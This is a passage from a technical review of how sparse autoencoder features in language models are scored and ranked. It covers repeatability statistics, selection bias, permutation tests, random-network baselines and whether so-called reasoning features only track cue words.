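Researchers often use scores to select the most interpretable features, so they need to know whether a repeat would select the same ones. Top-k Jaccard overlap compares the k highest-scoring features in two runs:

J = (features in both lists) / (features in at least one list)

Two lists of ten with five features in common contain 15 different features, so J is 5/15, or 0.33. Random lists overlap more when the pool is small. To correct for this, van der Ben and colleagues divide J by its approximate value for random lists from a pool of N features:

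lift = J / [k / (2N − k)]

Chance would produce a lift of 1. The highest possible lift is (2N − k)/k, which is 49 for 250 features and k = 10.

| Features shared by two top tens | J | Lift with 250 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 49 |

Chance alone would give an average of 0.4 shared features between two top-ten lists, so even with a lift of 5 or 10, most of the list has changed. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a pass mark of 2, which rankings can meet with an average of about 0.8 shared features. One shared feature is weak evidence that rankings agree more than they would by chance.

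Detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.75 across two explainers and a lift of 2.56, which corresponds to one shared feature in the top ten. These values pass both proposed thresholds, even though nine of the ten selected features changed with the explainer. Ties may have contributed, because detection scores move in steps of 0.05 and many features probably had the same score near the cut-off.

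With different wordings, detection on the same model had a lift of about 43, or roughly nine shared features out of ten. The number of shared features is easier to understand than the lift, and readers can compare it with k²/N, the number expected by chance.

### Shares of the variance

The headline claim of van der Ben and colleagues is that choices in the procedure account for more of the variance than the dictionary's architecture. They estimated these percentages, again for Pythia and then Apertus:

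| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The paper labels these as percentages of the total variance, but each set adds up to about 100 with no share for stable differences between features. Such differences must exist, because the ICCs for wording could not otherwise reach 0.93. The percentages therefore seem to be shares of only the variance from the five listed sources. Some differ from the main text, which gives 59% instead of 50% for the effect of draws on simulation with Pythia.

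Comparing architecture with the other sources is also difficult because a latent has no exact counterpart in a dictionary with another architecture, whereas the same latent can be scored on two corpora. A comparison of architectures can therefore use only averages and the overall spread of scores. For simulation on Pythia, average scores varied slightly more across the three architectures than across the four corpora, with standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.06. The much larger share for the corpus probably includes changes in individual latents, which the architecture share cannot include.

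There is strong evidence that procedural choices can change individual scores a great deal, but it is less certain that they matter more than architecture. Van der Ben and colleagues call their variance estimates approximate because they did not test every combination of choices. They also used one scorer, one layer per model and 100 to 267 features per condition, and do not claim that the result holds for other scorers, layers or architectures.

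### Averages and individual features

The low ICCs are consistent with the small variation that Chanin found in a dictionary's average score. If each feature's score has an independent error of 0.1, the average over 625 features has an error of 0.1/√625 = 0.004, the same size as that variation.

Many of the averages in the study by van der Ben and colleagues were stable too. Across the four corpora, average detection on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688, and average simulation from 0.567 to 0.705. But the averages don't show how much the top latents for simulation changed between corpora. The ten highest-scoring latents from one corpus had, on average, fewer than one in common with the ten from another.

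Averaging over features reduces errors that differ from feature to feature, but not a shift that affects every feature. The simulation averages varied by 0.65 across draws, so neither the individual simulation scores nor their average could be trusted. Several complete runs would reveal such a shift, but testing more features in one run would not.

A stable difference between averages may also have a cause other than feature quality. Average detection on Apertus was 0.70 for the BatchTopK dictionary and 0.62 for the other two. Different draws changed the average by only 0.005, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. The paper calls all the architecture differences on Apertus small, but its published figures put this one at about 0.7 standard deviations. However, only 130 of the 244 BatchTopK latents active on the Pile had ten activating passages, and a score based on one or two passages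 can easily be extreme. Before interpreting the gap as a difference in quality, a researcher should compare only latents with enough passages in every dictionary.

### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist and a Stability Check for detecting unreliable scores. For the check, a researcher repeats the whole evaluation several times, changing only one factor, and calculates the ICC and the top-k Jaccard lift. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. They recommend varying the draw first, because this takes few resources and often has a large effect.

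Failing the check is a good reason not to select individual features by their scores. The dictionary's average may still be reliable, and the scores may have failed only because the features are too similar to rank. Passing shows that the scores are somewhat repeatable for that factor, those features and that scorer. For example, detection on Pythia passed when the explainer changed but failed when the draw changed. Van der Ben and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum requirement and does not make a score valid. A scorer that always relied on the position of the marked token would also give very repeatable scores.

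A few additions make the check more informative without requiring more scoring runs. Reporting the standard deviation of the noise next to the ICC lets readers tell whether a low ICC comes from noisy scores or from similar features. Listing the average score for each run shows whether all the scores shifted together between runs. For rankings, the number of shared features is clearer than the lift. A researcher can also set a stricter standard in advance, such as seven shared features in the top ten.

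The ICC also helps to estimate how many runs are necessary. If the errors in different runs are independent, the reliability of a feature's average over K runs is:

reliability = K × ICC / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

Detection scores on Pythia have an ICC of 0.18 across draws, so averaging five draws gives a reliability of 0.52, and reaching 0.75 takes about 14 draws. Simulation scores have an ICC of about 0.12 after removing the common shifts, so reaching 0.75 takes about 22 draws. If the true ICC is zero, no number of draws will produce a meaningful ranking of those features.

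## Ranking features and checking the ranking against chance

To find the feature for a concept, researchers usually collect texts with and without the concept, score every feature on them and keep the few with the highest scores. The top feature's score is usually too high. Each measured score is the feature's true score plus an error that depends on the texts, and a feature is more likely to come first if its error is large and positive. On new texts the error is different and averages zero, so the score tends to fall.

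### The best of 16,384 useless features

The inflation is easiest to see when no feature is related to the concept. Suppose a researcher searches 16,384 independent features with continuous activations, using 50 texts with the concept and 50 without. Every feature's true AUC is 0.5, and the standard error is 0.058 by the formula given earlier. The measured AUCs are therefore 16,384 draws from an approximately normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.058.

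A normal draw lands more than 3.84 standard deviations above the average about once in 16,384 tries. The largest of that many draws is on average slightly further out, at 3.97 standard deviations:

expected best AUC = 0.5 + 3.97 × 0.058 ≈ 0.73

With 500 texts of each kind, the standard error is 0.018 and the expected best AUC is about 0.57.

| Useless features searched | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Best AUC, 50 texts per class | Best AUC, 500 texts per class |
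|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 16,384 | 3.97 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The best AUC that useless features reach by chance depends less on the number of features searched than on the number of texts. With 50 texts per class, searching a million features instead of 16,384 raises it by 0.05, while using ten times as many texts removes about two thirds of its excess over 0.5. For a rare concept with 10 positive texts and 10,000 negative ones, the best of 16,384 useless features would have an AUC of about 0.85.

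Sparse latents are zero on most texts, and these ties lower the highest AUC expected by chance. If every latent fires on exactly 10 of the 100 texts, no latent's AUC can exceed 0.60, which requires all ten firings to fall on texts with the concept. That happens by chance to about one latent in 1,700, so about ten of the 16,384 would tie for the highest AUC, and each would have a precision of 1. If each latent fired on only three texts, about 2,000 useless latents would have a precision of 1, so a ranking by precision needs a minimum number of firings.

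Correlation between features also lowers the maximum, but not by much unless it is strong. If the 16,384 features were 1,024 groups of 16 near copies, the expected best AUC would still be 0.69. If instead the errors of every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.66. The best score would then vary more from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 instead of 0.02, because a lucky set of texts would raise all the features' scores together.

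### When some features are real

The winner's score is also too high when some features do track the concept. Suppose that true AUCs are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average:

true AUC of the winner = 0.5 + ICC × (measured AUC − 0.5)

The ICC is the intraclass correlation from the previous section.

| | 50 texts per class | 500 texts per class |
|---|---|---|
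| ICC | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Expected measured AUC of the winner | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Expected true AUC of the winner | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The researcher with less data would report a higher score for a worse feature.

Neuroscientists long debated the same mistake in brain imaging, where they choose among thousands of locations. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) argue in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that selecting among noisy measurements can make an otherwise appropriate analysis circular. When they applied widely used analyses to noise that did not contain the effects in question, spurious effects still appeared.

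The bias can also affect comparisons that played no part in the selection. In a simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a region was chosen because it responded more to condition A than to condition D. The same data showed a significant difference between A and B (p < 0.01), although the simulation had set that difference to zero. Choosing the region with independent data removed the distortion. A researcher would repeat this error by choosing the latent that best separates medicine doses from film reviews, then using the same dose texts to show that it fires more on doses than on recipes. The selection favours latents whose activations on those dose texts are high by chance, which inflates both comparisons.

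Some selection on the same data is harmless. *Neural representations of situations and mental states*, a brain-imaging study, selected its measurements by reliability and argues that this did not bias its results, because the results also depended on a variable not used in the selection. Similarly, a researcher can drop latents that fire on fewer than 20 texts before computing AUCs, as long as the rule ignores which texts contain the concept.

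### Choosing on one set of texts and scoring on another

The simplest remedy, as with thresholds, is to choose the feature on one part of the documents and report its score on the other. In the example with no signal, the chosen feature's AUC would fall from 0.73 to an average of about 0.50 on 50 fresh texts of each kind.

Testing several candidates on the second part brings back some of the bias. If all five finalists are useless, the best of them will score about 0.57 on average. The researcher should therefore report all five scores, or only the score of the feature that ranked highest on the first part.

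The second part also stops being independent once someone looks at it and then changes the method. According to *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, a paper on classifying Alzheimer's disease, research groups inevitably reuse the same subjects as they try one idea after another, so they end up selecting whole methods as well as settings on those subjects. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first. A log of every layer, threshold and metric tried lets researchers count them later.

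### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how high the best score would be if the labels meant nothing:

1. Compute the activations once and record the best score in the real ranking.
2. Shuffle the labels "with the concept" and "without the concept" among the documents.
3. Repeat the whole search, including every feature, layer and threshold, and record the best score.
4. Repeat the last two steps about 1,000 times.

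p = (1 + shuffles whose best score is at least the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Suppose that the best of 16,384 features has an AUC of 0.74 on 50 texts of each kind. A useless feature chosen in advance would score that high less than once in 50,000 tries. But if the features are independent and have continuous activations, and the search is repeated with shuffled labels, the best feature would score at least 0.74 roughly one time in five. An AUC of 0.74 is therefore weak evidence that the feature distinguishes the two kinds of text.

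Unlike the formula, shuffling keeps the real activations, with all their ties and correlations. It also takes little compute, because the language model doesn't have to process the texts again. Researchers have to shuffle labels between whole documents, because shuffling the labels of single tokens treats related tokens as independent and gives p-values that are too small. Neuroscientists call this error pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

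A small p-value is evidence that the feature is related to the labels, but the relation can have an uninteresting cause. If all the texts with doses are leaflets and all the others are film reviews, any latent that responds to leaflets will pass the test. When both kinds of text come from several sources, shuffling the labels within each source removes this problem.

### Counting the whole search

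Researchers can also use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For 16,384 features, the error rate becomes about three in a million, so a feature needs an AUC of about 0.76 to pass with 50 texts of each kind, or 0.58 with 500. Searching 26 layers of the same width involves 425,984 comparisons, which raises the required AUCs to about 0.80 and 0.59.

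Trying five firing thresholds for a metric such as F1 multiplies the number of comparisons by five. Scores at neighbouring thresholds are usually similar, so a correction based on that number is stricter than necessary. A permutation test that repeats the whole search for each permutation accounts for this similarity without a separate calculation.

Someone who wants a list of candidates for further study may accept a few false ones. If 200 of the 16,384 features have p-values below 0.001, and chance alone would give about 16, roughly 8% of the list is probably false. This share is called the false discovery rate.

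Researchers can also avoid selecting anything. According to a Discover article about the work of Kriegeskorte and colleagues, they can map the whole brain and report every location equally, provided they account for the number of tests. For features, this means publishing the full distribution of scores next to the distribution from shuffled labels.

### The runner-up

A report that names only the top-ranked feature doesn't show how close the others came. With 50 texts of each kind, the best of 16,384 uninformative features scores about 0.014 higher than the second best on average, so a margin of that size means little.

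A researcher can test whether the top ranking is stable by repeatedly resampling whole documents, ranking all the features again, and counting how often the same one comes first. If latent 4217 comes first in 940 of 1,000 resamples, the evidence clearly supports ranking it first. If it comes first in only 300, and three other latents account for most of the rest, the four are about equally good and the report should include them all. In the example with no signal, the original top feature would come first in fewer than one resample in ten. The AUCs in these resamples are still too high because they are calculated on the same texts used to select the top feature, so the reported score should come from the held-out part.

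### Other kinds of chance

Held-out texts and shuffled labels control for luck in the choice of texts. But a feature can have a real and repeatable relation to a concept even if neither the language model nor the dictionary learned anything about that concept. Detecting this requires a null model, a comparison case that lacks the property a researcher wants to claim.

| Null model | What is random | What a margin over it supports |
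|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which texts count as having the concept | The feature is related to the labels |
| Random network | The language model's weights | The score reflects something the model learned |
| Frozen dictionary | Part of the dictionary | The score reflects something the dictionary learned |
| Random directions | All directions in two dictionaries | The dictionaries agree more than unrelated ones would |

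A null model is more informative when it contains everything that is known and uninteresting. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade may have presented existing knowledge as new discoveries because they did not test against such models.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the random-network null in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

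- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model)
- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that the word "dose" never looks the same twice

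Each dictionary was a TopK autoencoder with 32 active latents per token, trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote explanations for 100 random latents per dictionary and tested them by fuzzing, with AUC as the score.

The three randomised versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. Reconstruction metrics showed broadly the same pattern. With only 100 latents per dictionary, the comparison can't rule out small differences. For example, if individual latents' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, each dictionary's average has a standard error of 0.01.

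The scores also varied by layer. On Pythia-410M, they fell with depth in both the trained and randomised versions. The one-billion-parameter model showed no overall decline, and the trained version of the largest model seemed to get worse in the later layers. A fall in the autointerpretability score with depth is therefore not enough to conclude that a model has learned more complicated features in its later layers, since the score can also fall with depth in a model with random weights.

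A different measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens in its top-activating examples:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the total activation. The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on a single token and 3 if eight tokens have equal shares. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models. It was generally lower in randomised models and did not rise, because many of their latents fired on only one token or a few. One latent from an untrained model fired on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, simulation equipment and Asics shoes.

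### What a random network inherits from its input

Latents that fire on a single token are easy to explain, since "fires on the word 'tasks'" is a complete description. A random network can produce such latents because it represents the same token similarly each time. The control, which has trained weights but no consistent embeddings, supports this account, since its latents were the hardest to explain.

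Heap and colleagues also suggest that the input's sparse structure survives random layers. If an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz where most entries of z are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse code z, so a sparse autoencoder could still recover it. Random layers may also add sparsity. When the researchers passed structureless Gaussian inputs through a small random MLP, autoencoders could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as those from structured inputs. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in real transformers.

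So a good average score doesn't prove that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that the trained model's latents are meaningless, and equal scores for the trained and randomised models would not show this. In the randomised versions of the largest model, explanations scored worse for latents that fired on a wider range of tokens, while the trained version had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar difference in 2023, when they trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents but could make little sense of the others.

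A fairer comparison would match latents by entropy. If a latent fires on thirty different words and scores 0.85, the useful baseline is the score of random-network latents that also fire on about thirty words. The baseline for an "mg" latent is probably high, because a random network can also have an "mg" latent.

### Partly frozen dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted what the dictionary could learn. In a "frozen decoder", each latent's direction stays at its random starting value. In a "soft-frozen decoder", the direction can change, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. In a "frozen encoder", the weights that determine what activates each latent stay at their random starting values, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

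These results are for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The frozen decoder here started from random directions that follow the spread of the real activations.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
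| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average autointerpretability score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The paper's summary says the baselines "match" trained dictionaries, which seems too strong. Its headline figures use the best baseline for each metric, which is the frozen decoder for probing (0.69) and the soft-frozen decoder for editing (0.73). No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every metric, and picking the best of several noisy baselines introduces the same selection bias as picking the best of several features. Across three layers in two models, trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only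 three seeds per dictionary, the lack of a significant advantage in the other 19 probing and editing comparisons does not show that the baselines are equal to trained dictionaries.

Still, the margins on probing are small, and Korznikov and colleagues give a good reason. The probing test picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept. Almost any concept will be related to some of the tens of thousands of random directions in a trained model's activations. This relation can persist on new texts, so using held-out data won't remove it, but testing a frozen dictionary shows how large it is.

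The editing scores at layer 19 are even closer, with every version between 0.49 and 0.51, but this may be because none of the dictionaries supports useful edits there. The RAVEL score averages whether the intended attribute changed and whether the other attributes stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. Chanin found that most SAEBench metrics separate dictionaries less well than researchers assume, so a tie on one of them is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

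The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach a cosine of only about 0.09. The encoder in both decoder baselines can also freely learn what activates each latent. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. Some of the soft-frozen dictionary's performance therefore probably came from learning.

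Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence that reconstruction can mislead. It used 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at a time, and some were much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current evaluation methods, not rejecting sparse autoencoders.

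Dictionaries can also clearly beat a random baseline and still be no better than a simpler method. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested how much of an intended effect researchers could recover by changing activations along a dictionary direction. All 15 dictionaries beat a random direction of the same length, which recovered 13.4%. Only two beat the plain difference between the average activations of two groups. Changing only the training seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a comparison with one seed could have favoured either method.

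### Reproducibility against random dictionaries

The chance maximum also affects measures of whether two dictionaries agree. A common measure takes each latent in one dictionary, finds the most similar direction in the other, and averages these highest cosines. Even random dictionaries score above zero, as noted earlier. In d dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so for a dictionary with m latents:

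random baseline ≈ (expected maximum of m normal draws) / √d

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives a baseline of this kind that came within 0.03% of simulated values.

Liu trained dictionaries on a small transformer that does arithmetic with remainders. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), when agreement between seeds was still no better than random. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports that reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between decoders is within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement lagged behind in both what the latents fired on and what they did.

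Multiples of the baseline can mislead when the number of dimensions changes. On a layer of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu found agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times random, compared with 2.44 times for the arithmetic model, which has 128. For a dictionary of a few thousand latents in 1,024 dimensions, the random baseline is about 0.11, so 4.5 times random is a cosine of about 0.5, lower than the arithmetic model's 0.73. Reporting the score and the baseline separately is clearer.

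Beating the baseline does not prove that a feature was learned. When Liu restarted inactive latents during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of dictionaries trained without restarts. A researcher who stopped at epoch 10 would have reported high reproducibility, but Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to learned structure.

Latents that change with the seed can belong to groups of directions that recur, so low agreement is not always a bad sign. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reproduced this pattern on artificial data in which several true features share a few dimensions. It recommends stability across seeds as a null check for single latents. If a latent fails that check but its group recurs, a claim about the group may still hold.

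## Testing whether a highly ranked feature means what its label says

A feature can be correctly ranked first and still have the wrong label. Suppose a researcher finds the feature that scores highest on texts showing some concept C, labels it C, and confirms the score on fresh documents to rule out selection bias. This is evidence only that the feature responds to something more common in texts with C than in the comparison texts, which could be C itself or anything that accompanies it.

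### Rival explanations

The label of latent 4217 is "medicine doses", and it has at least four rivals:

| What the latent may respond to | Why it accompanies doses | Text without a dose that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Many doses contain "mg" | "Sodium 140 mg" on a food label |
| A format | Leaflets give instructions in short numbered lines | A recipe with the same layout |
| A topic | Doses appear in texts about medicine | A history of a hospital |
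| A length | The texts with doses are longer than the others | A long text about football |

Text length can affect the results when researchers score a text by its highest activation, because a longer text gives the feature more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire somewhere in 99% of texts with 500 tokens, but in only 39% of texts with 50 tokens. If every text with C has 500 tokens and every other text has 50, this useless feature has an AUC of about 0.80 when texts are scored only by whether it fires.

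A higher ranking on the same texts cannot rule out that a feature detects something that accompanies C rather than C itself. Suppose that a cue, such as "mg", appears in 95% of the texts with C and 5% of the others. A perfect detector of the cue has an AUC of 0.95. A detector of C that fires on 90% of the texts with C and 2% of the others has an AUC of 0.94, so the cue detector ranks higher. Collecting a hundred times as many texts of the same kind would only make that ranking more certain. A held-out set of these texts would not help either, because the cue accompanies C there too.

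The researcher needs to test the feature on different texts. If the cue appears in half of the texts with C and half of the texts without it, the cue detector's AUC falls to 0.50, while the detector of C keeps its AUC of 0.94 if the cue doesn't affect it.

### The search for reasoning features

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, and several research groups have looked for latents that represent this reasoning. They usually compare activations on written-out reasoning with activations on other text, then pick the latents that differ most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether latents chosen this way respond to reasoning or to words that accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

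They used two collections of written-out reasoning, one about hard maths problems and one about general questions. For text without reasoning, they used the Pile. From each source they took 1,000 passages of at most 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in each passage. They then calculated Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / (standard deviation within the groups)

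The 100 latents with the highest d became the candidates. Maths solutions and Pile passages also differ in topic, tone and layout, so several of the rival explanations above could account for a high d. Using short passages mostly rules out length as an explanation.

Two of the paper's own results are evidence against the candidates being general reasoning features. In one of their settings, Ma and colleagues ranked latents by AUC instead, and the top 100 had an average AUC of only 0.67. And on the Gemma-3 models, the candidates from the maths and general collections shared only 11 to 32 latents out of 100. That overlap is far larger than chance would produce, but latents that track reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

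### Inserting a few tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into Pile passages. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or adding two pairs of adjacent tokens. They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, again using Cohen's d, and classified each candidate by its largest effect across the eight methods.

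| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Strong effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Weak (0.2 to 0.5) | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | Maths | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

In the 14 main configurations (combinations of model, layer, reasoning texts and ranking metric), 45% to 90% of candidates fired more after the insertions. The paper's headline gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the other eight widen it to between 43% and 96%. These figures include weak effects; strong effects alone account for 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations, and at most 8% in the two Gemma-2 models.

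A weak effect is easy to overrate. If activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a d of 0.2 means that a random passage with insertions has a higher activation than a random one without them 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a d of 0.8. Taking the largest of eight effects inflates d only slightly. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a latent that didn't respond to the tokens would reach 0.2 less than 1% of the time.

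A bigger problem is that none of the eight methods inserts random tokens as a control, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from these particular tokens and how much from disrupting the passage.

The averages can also exaggerate the effect. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the same as on the maths texts (558). The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on the maths texts, so the insertions closed only about a third of the gap in medians.

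### Searching for counterexamples

The latents that did not respond to insertions might track something more abstract. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of them per configuration, 248 in total across the main ones. They gave each latent's strongest examples to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which worked in rounds:

1. It proposed a pattern that the latent might detect.
2. It wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning. A passage counted as a false positive if it activated the latent at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning examples.
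3. It paraphrased reasoning that had strongly activated the latent, again five times. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.
4. It stopped when it had three of each, or after ten rounds.

Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning feature. One latent that fired on explanations of how to break a calculation into parts also fired strongly on a passage about packing china that used the words "separately" and "individually". It barely fired on a reworded calculation of the time between half past ten and noon.

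A long enough search can find failures in almost any feature. A feature that responds to 95% of paraphrases will miss at least three of 50 paraphrases about 46% of the time, but at least three of ten only about 1% of the time. Most searches here were short. Of the 153 latents with a reported number of rounds, 75% needed at most two. So these latents failed too quickly to be nearly perfect detectors of reasoning.

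Some of the counterexamples may not be fair. A passage that plans how to pack china is arguably practical reasoning, and a paraphrase can lose some of the reasoning it should keep. In one original passage, the writer works out that a problem about stickers calls for subtraction, while the paraphrase only states the calculation. Gemini wrote the counterexamples and also gave the final verdict. The study also has no positive control, such as an artificial latent built to track reasoning, to confirm that the procedure can return a "genuine" verdict.

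### Why a sparse code may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this problem. They model the activation on a reasoning text as a cue plus everything else:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. This variation represents the many ways of writing the same reasoning. The dictionary already contains all k directions, and the code minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute activations. The best code then moves every coordinate xᵢ of h towards zero by λ/2:

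zᵢ = sign(xᵢ) × max(|xᵢ| − λ/2, 0)

The cue loses little because its whole strength is in one coordinate. The remainder has a standard deviation of only b/√(k − 1) in each coordinate, and the penalty sets most of these small values to zero. Suppose that a = b = 1, so the cue and the remainder are equally strong overall, and that λ/2 = 0.2. The code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length. It keeps about 50% of the remainder's squared length if the remainder is spread over four directions, but only 1.2% if it is spread over 100.

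The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If reasoning had one, the code could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. Ma and colleagues describe the model as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of how sparse autoencoders train.

### The steering argument

Researchers who reported reasoning features contrasted texts and also steered models, which means amplifying a feature while the model writes. Some found that steering made the reasoning longer and the model more confident. Ma and colleagues reply that amplifying a "wait" feature makes the model write "wait" more often, which can lead it to reconsider its answer even if the feature contains no information about reconsidering. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it on the earlier results.

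In their own small steering experiment, they amplified the top three candidates in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, and measured accuracy on AIME (a maths competition) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

| Latent amplified | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the paper's summary calls these changes minimal. The 13.6% is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. The experiment used only one strength (twice the latent's maximum activation) and had no random direction for comparison, so it can't distinguish damage to reasoning from damage to the model's writing in general.

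Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast. A latent might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or many latents might represent reasoning together. They give strong evidence that a high contrast score does not justify the label "reasoning", but much weaker evidence on whether sparse autoencoders can represent reasoning at all.

### Controlled tests

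A label has to be precise enough to fail a test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treat an explanation as a set of strings on which the neuron should fire. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" becomes "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". More than 30% of the explanations in the large collection they examined contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella, so a researcher should settle such cases before looking at the activations.

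The researcher can then run five tests, here for latent 4217:

1. Write minimal pairs, which differ only in whether C is present. "Take 200 mg of ibuprofen" and "Analyse 200 mg of ibuprofen" share the amount and the drug, but only one is a dose. The result is the average difference in activation within pairs, measured on the same tokens, together with the share of pairs in which the dose has the higher activation.
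2. Collect texts with the cue but without C, such as food labels that contain "mg".
3. Collect texts with C but without the cue, such as "two tablets at bedtime".
4. Paraphrase texts that contain C, and have people confirm that the meaning has survived.
5. Repeat the tests in new domains, such as veterinary notes or chat messages. A label can fit one corpus and fail on the next, as it did for the BERT neuron whose top sentences changed from song titles to novels.

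Each test is most useful when the rival explanations predict different results:

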